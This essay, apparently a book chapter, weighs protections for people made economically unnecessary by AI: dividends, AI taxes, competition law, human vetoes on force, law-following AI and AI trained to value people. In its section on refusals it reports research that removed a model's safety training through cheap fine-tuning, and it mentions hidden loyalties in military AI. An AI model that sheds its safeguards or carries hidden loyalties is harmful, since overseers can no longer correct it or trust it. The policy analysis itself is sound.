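In 2026 Alaska's legislature set the Permanent Fund dividend at $1,000 and added $200 for energy costs, for nearly 600,000 people, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). In *How to make the most of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check* (2026), White reports that an Anchorage financial adviser suggests dividing the money evenly between spending, saving and splurging. This is sensible advice for a bonus. The payment comes to slightly more than $3 a day, which nobody could live on in Anchorage.

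Walker ran for governor again in 2026. In June he proposed replacing the dividend with a single $10,000 payment, as Stone reports in *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program* (2026). By August he wanted to pay a dividend, according to Stone's *Former Alaska Gov. Bill Walker wants to boost development, stabilize finances* (2026). With a discount factor of 0.9, $10,000 is worth the same as $1,000 a year forever, so a resident who expected no more than the current dividend might have accepted the June offer, though children born later would have received nothing.

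The winner of the election, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, plans to amend the fund's clause in the constitution and has said he would consider protecting the dividend there as part of a wider deal. In *The fiscal amendment*, Keithley (2026) urges him to guarantee residents half of the yearly draw from the fund. Keithley campaigns for the dividend, but he bases his figures on the fund's own projections. His figures imply that the existing formula, if legislators followed it, would pay about $3.4 billion a year between fiscal years 2028 and 2036, or around $5,600 for each of 600,000 people.

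Alaska, which abolished its income tax in 1980, is good evidence that a democracy can pay people a dividend for decades without taxing their work. It is weaker evidence that a dividend would keep people alive, because most Alaskans have other income and live under federal law.

In the inequality, a public dividend counts as upkeep, because the state could keep the money. It gives the ruler no new reason to pay, and a hostile ruler could save money by removing the recipients, as in the model where a guaranteed share made killing profitable. Giving people their own shares improves the balance only if the ruler can't take the shares when it removes the owners. Suppose the household without work owns shares that pay 25 a year, lives on 20 and pays 5 in tax. The ruler no longer pays its upkeep, and the balance improves from −35 to −10. If the ruler can take the shares on removing the household,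 it gains another 25 a year, and the balance returns to −35.

### Taxes on AI

Most countries have no oil to fund a dividend. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write and that AI companies charge for. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the rate is 10 percent, the company would pay the government 10 cents. The government where the customer uses the AI would collect the tax, so countries without their own AI companies would also receive revenue.

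Cloud companies, which rent out the computers that run the models, would check the token counts. If they could not verify a count from outside, they would apply a typical rate for that kind of model. If that failed, they would inspect the model itself. A company that runs a model on its own computers could escape these checks, a problem Irwin and colleagues leave to future research.

The tax would apply only to final customers, not to businesses that use AI to make something else. This avoids discouraging investment, but the tax raises money only while people can afford to buy AI services. Irwin and colleagues design it for a period when labor's share of income has fallen but people still do most of the consuming. They set aside a later period in which AI systems do most of it. Even before then, raising the $9 trillion needed to support everyone at $3 a day would take $90 trillion of final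 AI sales at a 10 percent rate, or about 59 percent of world output in 2021.

A levy on what machines produce would not depend on customers in this way. Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, propose a "social automation" levy on the value that AI systems and robots add, after deducting allowable costs. Each large system would have a record naming its legal owner, who would owe the levy. The rate would rise when a company replaced workers or dominated its market, and fall when it trained people or created new jobs.

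The difficulty is deciding how much of a joint product the machines made. Suppose a worker alone can make 20, an AI system alone can make 60, and together they make 100. One method that Syed and colleagues suggest averages what each adds when it joins first and when it joins second. The worker adds 20 when joining first and 40 when joining second, and so gets credit for 30, which leaves 70 for the AI system. If the system could make 100 alone, the worker's credit would fall to 10 and the system's would rise to 90. The tax base would grow as people became less necessary, which is what a replacement for wage taxes has to do. But companies would know much more than tax officials about what their systems could do alone, and would have a reason to understate it.

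Part of the revenue would cut payroll taxes, which helps only people with jobs. The rest would go into a public wealth fund that paid dividends, insured displaced workers, and supported education and public services. Companies that received major public grants, computing power or contracts would also give the fund between 1 and 5 percent of their shares. If such companies earned profits equal to 20 percent of world output and paid them all out, a 5 percent stake would yield 1 percent of output. That would support everyone at $3 a day once output reached about six times its 2021 level. With a 1 percent stake, output would have to reach about 30 times its 2021 level.

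Governments have taken smaller steps. In 2017, South Korea moved to reduce a tax break for automation, and the European Parliament rejected a call for a robot tax. In August 2025, the US government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in return for grants, but did not set up a dividend for citizens. The token tax and the automation levy are researchers' proposals. Either could make people's upkeep affordable, but a government that stopped caring about them could spend the revenue on something else.

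### Tools that keep people useful

Drago and Laine would rather delay the loss of labor's value than rely entirely on redistribution afterward. They want developers to build AI that keeps people involved in production, such as tools that a small business can adapt to its local knowledge and run on its own computers. They worry that an AI worker could be cheap enough for a company to replace an employee but too expensive for most people to hire for themselves, for example at $20,000 a year.

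They accept that such tools will not keep people competitive forever, and that the tools could widen the gap between the most talented people and everyone else. In April 2025 they expected people to keep an advantage at vague tasks that need a lot of context for at least a few years. For the longer run, they propose AI agents that each work for one person, follow that person's judgment and earn income for them. The state would tax that income as the person's own.

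This would raise people's output in the inequality only while the agent needed its owner's judgment. If the agent could earn just as much without its owner, a ruler could remove the owner and keep the agent, and the arrangement would offer no more protection than owning shares. Drago and Laine would also forbid AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. Assadi proposes nearly the opposite, as do Salib and Goldstein. Drago and Laine's rule seems safer while people control the law, but it gives a powerful AI system less reason to respect that law later.

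### Competition and shared power

Antitrust regulators now mostly ask whether a merger will raise prices or slow innovation. The Sherman Act, the US antitrust law of 1890, was partly meant to stop private companies from gaining the power of kings, and Carvalho wants regulators to return to that aim. He wants them to measure how much of the economy one person controls. An investor could control companies worth $300 billion for about $90 billion by buying 51 percent of a company, which then buys 51 percent of others, which do the same again.

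If several companies sold comparable AI, no single company could cut off a country or a group of people from it, but competition would not make those people worth more to any of the companies. Carvalho concedes that powerful AI could end the need for workers even if it becomes cheap, and that the winners would then include more of the people who already have capital. Competition might even make neglect more likely if a company that spent money on people fell behind one that did not.

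He also proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose many officials, because a narrow elite cannot fund their campaigns or promise them reelection. Legislators chosen this way could still take bribes and would know less than career politicians, though he expects AI to make expertise less important in government. France, Canada and Ireland have chosen citizens' assemblies by lot to consider particular issues, which is easier than giving randomly chosen people a share of lawmaking power. Carvalho expects AI companies to lobby hard against stricter competition policy, and thinks citizens may need help from a rival faction within the elite.

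### Soldiers and machines that can refuse

Past rulers depended on soldiers who might refuse to shoot, and some writers want to preserve that check by law. Fisher argues in *Liberty by Design* (2025) that automation will remove it, along with officials' ability to resign or expose abuses. He proposes giving legislatures and courts their own AI to oversee an automated executive, with people still in charge.

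A state could also require many people to approve any use of force against civilians. Suppose 50 people must all agree, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing to approve a massacre. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is about 0.5 percent. But if each also has a 1 percent chance of wrongly refusing a legitimate order, such as one to stop an armed gang, they will block about 40 percent of those orders. Governments would be tempted to require fewer approvals for this reason, and a ruler planning a massacre could use the same reason as an excuse.

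Militaries already use a limited version of this rule. US missile crews need two officers to launch a nuclear weapon, which guards against a rogue officer. A 2023 Defense Department directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, and in 2024 the US and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. None of these measures lets anyone veto an order from the head of state.

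In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents, especially those with government powers, should have a legal duty to obey the law and should refuse illegal orders even from their owners. This would be another protection that makes removal harder without depending on human labor.

How much a law-following system would help depends on the law. The Nazi program that gassed disabled patients had no basis in published German law. When a judge, Lothar Kreyssig, objected in 1940, his superiors forced him out. A law-following system should also have refused to take part, though the regime could have replaced the system as it replaced the judge. But the US Senate had approved the treaty used to remove the Cherokee, and Kuwait's emir could change the rules on citizenship by decree. A system that checked only for legal authority might have helped carry out both the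 removal and the emir's decrees.

Anyone who can retrain an AI system can also remove its refusals. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Developers have better defenses now, but an army that owns its models can do the retraining itself. Davidson and his coauthors therefore recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and let independent experts check it for hidden loyalties.

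### Leaving, and help from abroad

People who can leave a country do not need its ruler to have a reason to keep them alive. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty in force since 1976, recognizes a right to leave any country. Rulers have often denied people this right because they needed workers. East Germany lost around three million people, many of them young and skilled, before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. A ruler who no longer needed labor might willingly let people leave.

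But the right to leave a country does not include a general right to enter another. Countries often admit migrants because they want their work, so automation could lead them to close their borders just as it gives more people a reason to cross them. In 1938, delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss refugees from Nazi rule, and hardly any offered to take many more. An open border also makes expulsion easier. Expulsion is far better than killing, as it was for the Highland tenants who went to Canada, but people would still lose their homes.

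Other states can discourage a government from removing a population by promising to punish it. After the First World War, Poland signed a treaty that let the League of Nations oversee how it treated minorities, but it stopped cooperating in 1934 and faced few consequences. The Genocide Convention of 1948 obliges its members to prevent genocide, but in April 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the UN Security Council voted to cut its peacekeeping force there to 270.

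These guarantees failed mainly because the guarantors did not want to fight, which has little to do with the value of the victims' labor. Automated forces could let a government intervene while risking fewer of its own soldiers. But only countries with powerful AI could do this, which adds to Carvalho's case for democracies to build their own systems instead of depending on American ones. Automated intervention would also help only if some of those countries' governments still answered to their people.

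### AI systems that value people

Training AI systems to care about people is the only one of these proposals that would directly raise the value a ruler places on lives. It might be the only protection left if an AI system ruled. Under a person who ruled through AI systems, the systems' concern for people would work more like a soldier's conscience, and it could stop harm that a system that only followed the law would permit.

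AI companies have begun trying to build such protections into their models without any law requiring it. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, its Claude models are meant to care about people and to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The document compares such a refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But it does not cover all of Anthropic's specialized models, and the company can rewrite it.

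If AI systems are trained to care about people, that care would not depend on whether people work, but it may not last. Systems that help design their successors might not pass it on, and a government could demand a system without it. Even a system that kept caring about people might act on that care in ways they would hate, as Yudkowsky and Soares warn.

The table compares the proposals.

| Proposal | Effect on the ruler's gains and losses | Does it need people to be useful? | Who could cancel it | What governments had done by late 2026 |
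|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund and dividend | Pays for upkeep | No | Legislature or governor | Alaska has paid one since 1982 |
| Token tax | Makes upkeep affordable | Yes, as paying customers | Legislature | Debated or adopted milder robot taxes |
| Automation levy and public shares | Makes upkeep affordable | No, apart from job credits | Legislature | US took a stake in Intel, with no dividend |
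| Tools for individuals | Raise people's output | Yes | Suppliers, or anyone with cheaper machines | Mainly a proposal by writers |
| Competition policy | Divides control over AI | No | Regulators and legislature | Long-standing law, with a different aim |
| Human consent to force | Raises cost of removal | Only because the rule requires them | Whoever commands the forces | Two-officer launches; 2023 US directive |
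| Law-following AI | Raises cost of removal | No | Whoever can change the law or retrain the AI | A proposal by legal scholars |
| Right to leave | Makes expulsion easier than killing | Often, to gain entry elsewhere | Either country | Treaty in force since 1976 |
| Foreign guarantees | Raise cost of removal | No, but guarantors must care | The guarantors | Genocide Convention of 1948 |
| Training AI to value people | Raises value placed on lives | No | Whoever can retrain the AI | Left mostly to AI companies |

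### Why timing matters

Several of these writers think people should secure protections while they can still withhold their labor. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass token taxes before they lose the incentive to do so. Fisher warns that citizens who wait until strong AI arrives may no longer have the power to fix their institutions.

Suppose workers could cost owners 100 this year by striking, then 80, 60, 40 and 20 in the following years, and nothing after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, those threats are worth about 263 today, so owners would agree to pay up to 26 a year forever to end them. If workers waited a year to make the deal, the remaining threats would be worth 181 and owners would pay at most 18 a year, falling to 2 if workers waited until the fifth year.

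Carvalho gives another reason to act early, which does not depend on strikes. Nobody yet knows who will own the machines, so even people who are rich today might accept strong protections as insurance. Once it is clear who the owners are, they will have less reason to agree.

Acting early also has drawbacks. Albrecht argues that a capital tax would hurt workers while they still need equipment, but his argument applies much more to the next few years than to a fully automated economy. Voters would also have to design rules for machines that do not yet exist. They could avoid some of these problems by passing a tax now that takes effect only when labor's share of income falls below a set level, though a later legislature could repeal it before then.

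### What a later ruler could undo

The strike example also shows the main objection to fixing terms early. After the fifth year, the owners have no reason to keep paying. If they stop then, the workers will have given up their bargaining power for a promise and received 26 a year for five years, worth about 108. That is less than half of the 263 they could have received by demanding money every year.

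Workers would therefore do better to ask for things that give them some control later, such as votes, shares with voting rights or a veto over automated weapons. But a ruler with enough force could take these away too. English Jews and the Cherokee had legal protection until the people who controlled the courts and soldiers stopped honoring it. Benefits can also be cut without force, as when one Alaska governor lawfully halved the state's dividend.

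Fisher proposes designing institutions that would survive the election of a would-be tyrant, so the order of the reforms matters. Human consent, competition among AI suppliers and law-following systems come first because they affect whether anyone can gain sole control of automated force. If they work, voters can defend dividends and taxes through ordinary politics, and repair them when they fail. A constitutional clause protecting the dividend would do little once one person had sole control of that force.

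A ruler with an obedient automated army could cancel most of the protections in the table within days. Foreign states might still threaten to intervene, and the ruler might care about some of the population. AI systems might also refuse the worst orders, but only if their developers had trained them to refuse and the ruler had not yet retrained or replaced them.
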